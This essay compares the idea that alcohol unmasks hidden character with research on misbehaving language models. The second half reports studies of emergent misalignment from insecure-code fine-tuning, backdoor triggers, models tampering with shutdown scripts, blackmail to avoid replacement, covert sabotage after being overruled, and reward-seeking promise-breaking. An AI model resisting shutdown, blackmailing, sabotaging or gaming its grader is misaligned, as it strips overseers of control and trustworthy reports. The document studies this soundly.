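But dieters' liking for sweets isn't hidden. Most would admit to it if asked, and would add that they also want to lose weight. Alcohol made their liking a better predictor of what they did, but that doesn't mean they secretly rejected their diets. As with the mild man's contempt, a real motive can prevail for an evening because the opposing one has weakened.

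A racial association is further from being a motive. The test measures how readily a person links a group with "disliked", and someone can make that link without any urge to act. According to Hofmann and colleagues, psychologists generally assume that such associations do not depend on whether the person thinks they are true. For example, a woman who was bitten by a dog as a child may link dogs with danger, yet believe that her neighbour's old spaniel is harmless and want to stroke it. If she drinks three glasses of wine and shrieks when the spaniel comes near her, it would be odd to conclude that she secretly hates it.

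Associations are also less permanent than a hidden self is supposed to be. Hofmann and colleagues note that scores on these tests change with bodily needs such as hunger and craving, so some of what a test detects before dinner may be gone afterward. Automatic scores are therefore an imperfect substitute for the private sober measures in the table of predictions, and a confidential questionnaire would in some ways be better.

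Someone who believes that drunkenness unmasks people could answer that people use the views they endorse to hide from themselves. Sripada's puritan, who cares about sex while sincerely condemning it, shows that this is possible. However, a care in Sripada's sense is much more than a quick reaction. A racist in this fuller sense would be pleased by bad news about the people he dislikes. Sorting tests don't measure that, so a drunken remark that matches someone's score on such a test is evidence of an association but only weak evidence of hatred.

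### What became of the drunken ambitions

Wishes might support the proverb better than prejudices do, because people often hide their wishes out of fear of failure. In Sevincer and Oettingen's two experiments on relationship goals, reported in *Alcohol Breeds Empty Goal Commitments* (2009), drinkers felt strongly committed even to goals they had little chance of achieving. This commitment could easily be read as a longing that caution normally suppresses.

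The students' answers before drinking make this unlikely. They had already rated the importance of their goal, at an average of about 6 out of 7 in both experiments, so their wish to start a relationship or visit a brother in France was known while they were sober. Alcohol weakened the link between their chances of reaching the goal and their commitment to it. In the second experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.77 in the placebo group but only 0.20 among the drinkers, which was not statistically significant.

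Sevincer and Oettingen asked the drinkers about their chances again after the drinks, and the average estimate had hardly changed, so they had not become more optimistic. The students still knew that the odds were poor but no longer took them into account when they said how determined they were. Similarly, the drinkers in Loersch's experiment used a single feeling to answer two different questions.

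Three weeks later, 55 of the 63 students reported what they had done about their goals. In the placebo group, students who had felt more committed had done more, with a correlation of 0.58. Among the drinkers, the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

On the table's question about what persists after people sober up, this result favours the cue-driven account. The drinkers may still have meant what they said, just as someone on a beach in August means it when he says he will move to the coast.

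Counting actions is a crude way to measure effort. One student listed going out with fellow students and another listed a talk with her boyfriend, and a single difficult conversation might matter more than five evenings out. But the drink revealed little if the students had openly declared their wishes beforehand and their strong commitment did not predict what they did afterwards.

### Orderly choices at high blood alcohol

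Drunk people may choose more or less at random, in which case their choices can't reveal a stable preference, hidden or not. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro tested this in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar* (2013) by asking people in a bar to make choices that economists use to check for consistency.

Their first test used the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a rule that a person's choices must not contradict each other. Suppose a woman buys two beers and one bag of crisps when she could have afforded one beer and three bags. She seems to like the first combination at least as much as the second. If prices change so that the first combination costs less than the second, and she then buys the second, she breaks the rule.

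The other test concerned gambles. Someone who prefers a guaranteed 30 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 45 dollars should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 30 dollars to a 20 per cent chance of 45 dollars, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Many sober people break this rule, which economists call the independence axiom.

People whose blood alcohol was well above the legal limit for driving obeyed both rules about as often as sober people did. Drinkers therefore seem to have preferences and to act on them in an orderly way, which is evidence against the idea that drink simply scrambles people's judgement.

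The result doesn't show that people have the same preferences when sober. A woman could choose cautiously while sober on Monday and boldly while drunk on Saturday, and be consistent each time. This would fit Kant's view that drink brings in a different temperament, since a temporary temperament can be as consistent as a permanent one. To support the unmasking account, researchers would need to show that her bold choices match a trait, attitude or wish she already had when sober.

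Burghart and colleagues found signs of such a shift in their third experiment. Men's willingness to take risks did not vary with their blood alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low levels but became more willing to take risks as the level rose. They estimated that women would be as willing as men at nearly twice the legal limit.

The people in the bar decided for themselves how much to drink, so the results do not establish that women are secretly as daring as men and that alcohol removes a caution they have learned. Women who drink a great deal in bars may be more willing than other women to take risks when sober, in which case the alcohol need not have changed or revealed anything. Testing the same women on two evenings, with alcohol on one and a placebo on the other, would settle that point. Answering the table's question about consistency would also require some gambles that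 make the prize salient and others that make the possible loss salient. The two axioms check whether a person's choices fit together, but not whether a different cue would lead that person to choose differently.

### The drunk man on the footbridge

*Why do people behave immorally when drunk?* (2015) says that moral philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to research on alcohol. It argues that this research fits badly with sentimentalism, roughly the view that moral judgement depends mainly on feeling. Drunk people often have plenty of feeling, so if they behave worse, they may be missing some other ability that restraint requires.

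One finding seemed to suggest that drunk people lacked feeling. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people refuse. Philosophers call pushing him the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives. In *The drunk utilitarian*, Duke and Bègue (2015) questioned people in French bars and found that those with higher blood alcohol levels were more willing to push him.

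The result puzzled psychologists, many of whom, as *Beyond Trolleyology* explains, had thought that people must suppress a horrified first reaction before they can choose to sacrifice one man for five. Alcohol weakens this control, so it should have made people *less* willing to push. Duke and Bègue suggested that reduced empathy explained their finding better than increased deliberation did. Someone who believes that drunkenness unmasks people could go further and say that alcohol had revealed how little some of them care about a stranger.

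However, Duke and Bègue did not decide how much anyone drank. People who are less troubled by harm may drink more heavily, so the alcohol may not have caused their colder answers. The researchers also questioned only about a hundred people, and the correlation was modest, at about 0.3.

Experiments that assigned participants their drinks have not confirmed the effect. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* divided 48 students between a placebo and two doses of alcohol. Neither dose changed their moral judgements or what they did in a virtual-reality version of the footbridge dilemma. However, the sample size, which was based on Duke and Bègue's, was too small to rule out a modest effect.

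*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a later review, notes that participants in the virtual-reality test were more likely to sacrifice the man in the simulation than to approve of doing so in a written story, whatever they had drunk. The format of the dilemma affected their choices more than alcohol did. It is hard to say which response showed their real morality, and drinking did not help to identify it.

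Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues then ran a much larger test, randomly assigning 329 people in Poland to drink alcohol, a placebo or plain juice. The drinkers reached a blood alcohol concentration of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. Participants rated their willingness to push the man from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The averages were 3.1 after alcohol, 3.3 after the placebo and 2.6 after plain juice, and the researchers found no significant effect of drinking on moral choices of this kind. Since the placebo group was at least as willing to push as the drinkers, there is no sign that alcohol itself revealed a hidden willingness to do so.

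The drinkers in the bars may have been much drunker, so a larger dose could still have an effect. At ordinary doses, though, the link between drunkenness and utilitarian choices seems to reflect who gets drunk in bars more than what alcohol does to them.

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also asked the same 329 people how much money they would want for doing various unpleasant things in secret, with no bad consequences for themselves. These included kicking a dog hard in the head and cursing their parents to their faces. Answers ranged from 1 (for free) through 6 (for a million dollars) to 7 (not for any money).

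| Kind of act | Plain juice | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming a person or animal | 6.33 | 6.03 | 6.01 |
| Degrading or disgusting acts | 5.98 | 5.75 | 5.43 |
| Unfairness | 5.73 | 5.66 | 5.86 |
| Disloyalty | 6.05 | 5.93 | 5.96 |
| Disrespect for authority | 5.00 | 4.68 | 5.06 |

Compared with people who knew they had drunk only juice, the drinkers wanted less money to harm someone or do something degrading. The other three differences were not significant. The researchers had added these questions after registering their plan for the study, and only the result for degrading acts remained significant after their strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

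The researchers suggest that alcohol may have made people less concerned about giving respectable answers, which is close to the unmasking account. If that were the whole explanation, the drinkers should also have been more willing to admit that they would cheat or betray people for money. Instead, they asked for slightly more money on average to act unfairly than people who had drunk plain juice.

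Expectancy explains the answers about harm better. The placebo group drank a glass of juice that the researchers had sprayed with alcohol, and their price for harmful acts such as kicking a dog fell by almost exactly as much as the drinkers' did. People who thought they had been drinking may have felt freer to give a shocking answer, or may have answered as they imagined a drunk person would.

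## Does a misbehaving language model show a hidden character?

The evidence about hidden character is in some ways better for language models than for drinkers. Nobody can repeat the mild man's birthday dinner with one remark changed, but researchers can run almost that experiment on a model. They can copy it, train each copy slightly differently, ask all the copies the same questions and inspect the activity inside them.

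### A mask or a cast of characters

In June 2025, Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio described in the *Wall Street Journal* how they spent twenty minutes and ten dollars on OpenAI's developer platform to get disturbing responses from GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The model produced fantasies about America's downfall and the killing of ethnic groups, in its usual cheerful tone. Bownds (2025), in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, quotes their conclusion that "disturbing tendencies lie beneath" the model's safety training.

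The view that misbehavior shows a language model's hidden character applies the unmasking account of drunkenness to machines. Some researchers call language models shoggoths, after monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a popular drawing shows a shoggoth wearing a mask. The monster stands for whatever the model learned from a huge amount of text, and the mask stands for post-training.

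The character a language model is trained to play can look superficial. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, OpenAI made its first assistant character by training a model on sample conversations that people had written, then hiring 40 contractors to rank its responses. The resulting "Assistant" had little personality. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that current methods of making models behave as intended are "highly superficial". He adds that deep down a model seems capable of any behaviour. If so, its misbehaviour may not reveal a particular hidden character.

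The fullest statement of the cue-driven account is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. To predict how a story continues when Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a language model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. With enough text, it learns to produce the speech and conduct of many personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Post-training then refines one persona, called the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. On this account, if an assistant turns nasty, training or context has probably shifted it towards a different character.

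Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus published versions of this idea in 2022, before it had its current name. Janus called language models "simulators". In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the models' output as role play.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the underlying model is a shoggoth with its own aims, and it plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. In between, a crude mechanism might pick whichever persona keeps users talking, even though no persona has that goal. Marks and colleagues are unsure which is closest to the truth. They also think that some attacks on models, which use strings of near-nonsense, merely spoil the portrayal of the Assistant, roughly as one could change a character by "intoxicating the story's author".

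### Six thousand pieces of unsafe code

Both sides cite an experiment that Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported in February 2025. They collected 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on this small, specialised set.

The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also praised the Nazis and, when the researchers gave it a prompt from someone fed up with their husband, suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour had spread far beyond the narrow coding task.

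Quanta Magazine reports that the model gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20 per cent of the time, and to a larger set 5.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. If the training had revealed a hidden character, the model should have given misaligned answers more often, although someone who believes in such a character could say that the training revealed it only partly.

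Other details are harder for the unmasking account to explain. The model trained on insecure code kept some of its restraint and refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe. They also compared it with models fine-tuned not to refuse dangerous requests. Those models had lost much of their restraint, yet they gave malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?" far less often. Such fine-tuning is about as close to simple disinhibition as a language model can get, but it did not produce a malicious character as the insecure code did.

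Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. It is hard to see how praise for bad recorder playing could weaken safety training. Perhaps people who profess such tastes online are often trolls and the model had learned that association, but this is a guess made after seeing the result.

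### Code for a class, and code behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not make them misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not become broadly misaligned either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) restates both results, although its subtitle describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. Erosion does not easily explain the teaching result, because if training a model to write unsafe code wears away its safety alignment, it should do so whatever the user's reason for wanting the code.

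Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program may well be malicious, but writing them for a teacher is helpful. Similarly, a child learns to bully if adults praise bullying, but learns to act if they praise the child for playing a bully in a school play.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a remedy. During training, they placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the bad examples, then removed it for the test. The resulting models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. The instruction worked only if it described the bad behaviour.

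The researchers also trained a model whose misbehaviour depended on a trigger. Half of its 12,000 training examples paired insecure code with an odd string of characters in the request, and the other half had secure code and no string. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers when it was absent. The string had this effect only after the researchers trained the model to respond to it, so the result is not evidence that a malicious character had been waiting for that signal, though a believer in unmasking could still interpret the string as revealing one.

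Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1 and got misaligned answers when they added cues from the training requests to their questions, such as a statement that the task was educational. They had similar results when they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned recipes made up a fifth of the examples, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent when they asked about being bored on a fishing trip.

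| What the model was trained on | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | Some misaligned answers | No cue needed |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Aligned | Misaligned answers if the question resembles the teaching requests |
| Insecure code with a trigger, secure code without | Aligned | Misaligned answers if the trigger is present |
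| Safe recipes and poisoned fish recipes | Aligned | Misaligned answers to some questions about fish or the sea |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good conversation | Aligned | Misaligned answers if the prompt resembles a coding task |

These results fit the cue-driven account, since the same model behaves like two different characters depending on a detail in the prompt. They fit less well with the comparison to the school play. If a teacher's request makes writing bad code innocent, the model should not have learned to misbehave from it, and a mention of education should not make it misbehave later. Dubiński and colleagues found that even instructions with the opposite meaning to the one used in training could act as triggers if they had a similar form.

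*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests part of the reason suppressed behaviour returns. More of it returned when a prompt more closely resembled the training context in the model's internal activity, and this resemblance predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. So a model may link misbehaviour with a kind of context, regardless of what that context implies about anyone's intentions.

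### The villain inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o, which they could inspect directly because they work at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

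Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satire.

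They identified these characters in a public collection of web text, not in GPT-4o's own training data, so they showed what the feature responds to but not exactly where it came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closer to tracing the source in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four models with public weights and matched them against a million documents from an open training collection. The best matches were stories about villains and domination.

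A feature that represents stock villains is much less alien than a shoggoth. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice recommended robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. A supposedly secret goal can be just as clichéd. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and they think it extremely unlikely that anything in the model's post-training rewarded that goal.

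The most direct test of the mask idea used a version of GPT-4o without safety training. If safety training masks a malicious character, this version should have been openly malicious from the start. It scored 7 per cent on Wang and colleagues' measure of misalignment because of behaviour in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning, so the bad advice had its effect whether or not there was safety training to undo.

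This is good evidence against the simple mask picture, with two qualifications. OpenAI had still trained that version to be helpful, so it was not a bare text predictor. Safety training can also evidently suppress some misalignment, because when the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for bad answers instead of giving it examples to copy, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

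Good behaviour was easy to restore, at least on the usual questions. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o was left with a single ambiguous answer on the test. A similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent. On the persona account, this small amount of training selected a better character, while on the unmasking account it hid the model's true character again.

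The last row of the table gives the unmasking account some support. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, Dubiński and colleagues' models seemed cured until a prompt resembled the coding task. Later training had hidden a bad tendency that was still present, and the cue revealed it. But the researchers had introduced that tendency by training the models on insecure code.

### Was the villain there all along?

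GPT-4o could write a villain's lines before anyone fine-tuned it. That ability might seem to be a masked disposition, like the fragility of the packed glass.

Whether a misbehaving model shows a hidden character depends on which disposition one means. A model trained only to predict text will continue a villain's speech as a villain and a nurse's speech as a nurse. Post-training hardly hides this ability, since anyone can ask an assistant to write a villain's speech for a novel. The claim that post-training masks a malicious character requires a standing tendency to treat users with malice when nothing in the text calls for it. The version of GPT-4o without safety training did not show this tendency.

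If being present before post-training makes a persona the model's true self, the helpful professional has as good a claim as the villain. Marks and colleagues cite research by Christina Lu and others on a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. The existence claim, as used earlier for drinkers, is therefore true of both personas, but it doesn't show which is stronger or more truly the model's own.

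None of this rules out an agent behind all the characters. Marks and colleagues report one result that fits such an agent better than their others. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written in a user's voice, that described a coin toss between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model tends to choose, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it avoids. The model only had to predict the next word, yet it gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities in tests of this kind.

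A system that only simulated characters should have no preference about how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other text, or that the underlying model has taken on the Assistant's preferences. In either case, the preference was for the harmless task, so if this result does reveal something beneath the Assistant character, what it reveals is much like the Assistant.

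### Do a model's values stay the same in every role?

If a single hidden agent plays every character, some trace of its own preferences should appear in each one. To look for that trace, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) had two models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted the choices. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones on this measure when the models were in their default assistant role, but the order reversed when the researchers instructed the model Gemma-3-27B to be evil.

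The evil persona's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's, at −0.15. Even so, the measure built from the Assistant's choices predicted the evil persona's choices with a correlation of 0.24. Strengthening the pattern made the evil persona more evil. Different characters apparently share some of the machinery for rating things as good or bad but rate different things as good. The researchers found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas, which one might have expected if a shoggoth were behind them.

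Most of this evidence comes from characters the researchers created with prompts. In the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the measure barely carried over between the Assistant and a sadistic persona produced by fine-tuning. Larger models may keep their characters more separate, which would make a shared hidden agent, if one exists, even harder to find.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models have firm values even without a change of role. If a model prefers curing a hundred patients to building a park, for example, it should also prefer curing a thousand. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ranked from least to most desirable, and had models compare every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 became steadily more likely to choose the better statements in only 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it could reason first. The test was strict,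 since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counted as a failure. Even so, this is far from the consistency of Burghart's drinkers, who followed the economists' rules about as well as sober people did.

Assigned personas are not very stable either. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), researchers placed ten personas in three different stories and trained a program to recognise each persona by its behaviour. On a story it had not seen, the program was right 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that mentioning a country in a prompt changed the values that models expressed, but not always towards that country's answers to the World Values Survey.

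This instability counts against both a hidden agent with firm values of its own and the strongest version of the persona account, in which a model selects a complete character and sticks to it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says it is unproven that models can form a lasting goal of undermining human control, as opposed to a strategy that depends on context.

### Chimpanzees, actors and motives

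Some researchers think both sides are too quick to find motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

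Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers do something similar when they write a story that pushes a model towards misconduct and then treat the misconduct as evidence of its motives. In one well-known test, a model playing a company's assistant used an employee's affair for blackmail, but the scenario left it no other way to reach its assigned goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model that sometimes finishes a task and sometimes shuts down to one that is told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better. The second model's recommendations might vary in the same way, and nobody would call that rebellion.

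They also compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance reveals little about what the actor himself wants and doesn't predict how he will behave offstage.

Their complaint about missing controls is fair for many of the studies they discuss, but weaker against emergent misalignment. Betley's questions did not push the model towards murder, and his team counted the answers and compared them with those of differently trained models. Stress tests such as the blackmail scenario are meant only to find out whether a failure can happen at all. One clear case is enough for that, but not for working out how often the failure happens or why.

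In reply to the objection about motives, Marks and colleagues agree that it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the underlying model, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. One can then predict, for instance, that an Assistant averse to harmful requests will probably also object to retraining that would make it comply with them. The comparison with an actor supports this reply as much as the critique, because most users meet only one character. It would also be hard to describe deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes and what it is trying to make someone else believe.

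However, unlike an actor playing a gangster, who fires blanks, a model with access to a company's email can send an employee a real threat, whatever role it is playing. The employee has been blackmailed whether the model was following a cue or a lasting aim. The difference matters for predicting further threats, but no one can tell which it was from a single transcript of the first.

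## What happens when a model's cues are changed, or the model is impaired?

A researcher can test whether a model would make the same threat again by changing one detail of the situation and rerunning the model. This changes the model's cues, whereas alcohol impairs the drinker and leaves the cues the same. At the birthday dinner, the friend makes the same joke whether the mild man has drunk six glasses of wine or none. An adversarial prompt also changes only the cues. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, are the same after a hostile prompt as after a polite one.

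A model facing an adversarial prompt is therefore more like a sober person who has been provoked or lied to, which limits what a reversal can prove. A warning made drinkers more careful than sober people who had seen the same warning, so the difference was evidence about alcohol. If a warning makes a model more careful, that shows only that the model responds to warnings, as most sober people do.

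The word "attention" can also mislead. In a language model, attention is a calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to predicting the next one. A hostile prompt does not reduce the model's capacity for this calculation, so a model that neglects part of its instructions is not myopic in the way a drinker may be.

Changing the cues is still useful if one asks which cues affect the behaviour. If a shop assistant takes money from the till only when a colleague has told him it is his share of the tips, he has probably made a mistake. If he takes it only when the camera is off, he probably wants the money. His behaviour depends on a cue in both cases, but only the second pattern suggests a lasting motive.

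### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Some models have got round attempts to switch them off, which could be a sign of a hidden will to survive. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Partway through a set of maths problems, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems.

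According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), one sentence in the instructions telling models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. If these models had a strong will to survive, one sentence should not have made such a large difference to some of them. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the sentence less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

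A team at Google DeepMind ran its own version of the test in 2025, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted it as a failure if the model did anything other than proceed directly to the shutdown, even if it only tried to save its work first.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro, or changed | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and the model must comply | 84% |
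| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths problems are finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the hardest to explain as a will to survive. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it faced deletion, and should have resisted even after finishing the maths. The team concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from doing so. The model also often wrote in its reasoning that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

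Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks, as their paper's title indicates. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring the clearer instructions are. A sceptic can argue that the model had inferred that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, which is true of almost any task. A developer can add an instruction about shutdown, but cannot add one for every harmful step that might help a model finish. This is a good reason to worry about future models with more ambitious tasks, but it doesn't make the maths experiment evidence that any model values its own survival.

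Newer models resist shutdown less when they can tell who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed to stop in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in all three settings. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B in one setting.

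In the same setting, Fable 5's failures rose from zero to 23 per cent when the researchers removed the means of checking. Some of this may have been sensible caution, since the wariness that makes a model harder to trick can also make it look disobedient. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Fable 5 wrongly stopped for only one of 32, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

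Caution does not explain every failure. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Another request told it to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, but it planned to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These cases look like a tendency to finish the job, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. The tests covered only goals given in the models' instructions, so they can't show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had picked up in training.

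### Blackmail, and the name of the blackmailer

The better evidence for self-preservation comes from the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They varied what the model stood to lose. Most models still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the company planned to replace them with a model that had the same priorities. An unfinished task cannot easily explain this. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others wrote that the information about their replacement might be unreliable. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mix of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and doubts about the scenario.

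Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. Haiku 4.5 also often remarked that it was in a test, and Willison (2025) quotes the document that accompanied the model, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for that reason.

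*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, shows why that kind of training can be misleading. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. It had apparently learned how to behave in only one kind of scene. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma matched the best results of training on imitation tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved behaviour more widely.

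In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, a cue that should have been irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to how AI systems usually behave in such stories. In line with this, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

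Someone who believes in unmasking could fairly point out that, on this explanation, the bad behaviour came from before post-training, which had failed to cover it up. But a wish to survive should not depend much on what the scenario calls the model. The effect of the name fits the persona account in the previous section better, because a different name makes it easier for the model to continue the story as some other character.

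Newer models that pass one test are not reliably safe in others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a model working in an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, but its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

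Lynch and colleagues also found that one model's behavior can vary widely. In a simulated company closure, GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide a payment from investors in one run. In another it refused to send a misleading notice, and in a third it sent the notice and later warned the investors against it. The conversations differed because another AI system played the user, but the fraud was much the same. It would be hard to say which run revealed GPT-5.5's character. Lynch and colleagues also caution that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

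### What the grader wants

The experiments so far mostly show that models' behaviour depends on the details of a prompt. To find a tendency that doesn't depend on a single cue, researchers need to predict how a model will respond to many cues. The best evidence of this kind concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often automatic) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

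A model that has learned to do what its developers want and one that has learned to please its grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

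| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made all the copies more honest, but this can't easily explain the gap, because both copies had read about it.

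The researchers' coding tests make it less likely that the later version was just more easily influenced by anything it had read. In these tests, the documents described trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their preference between two other authorities changed comparatively little when the documents set those authorities against each other.

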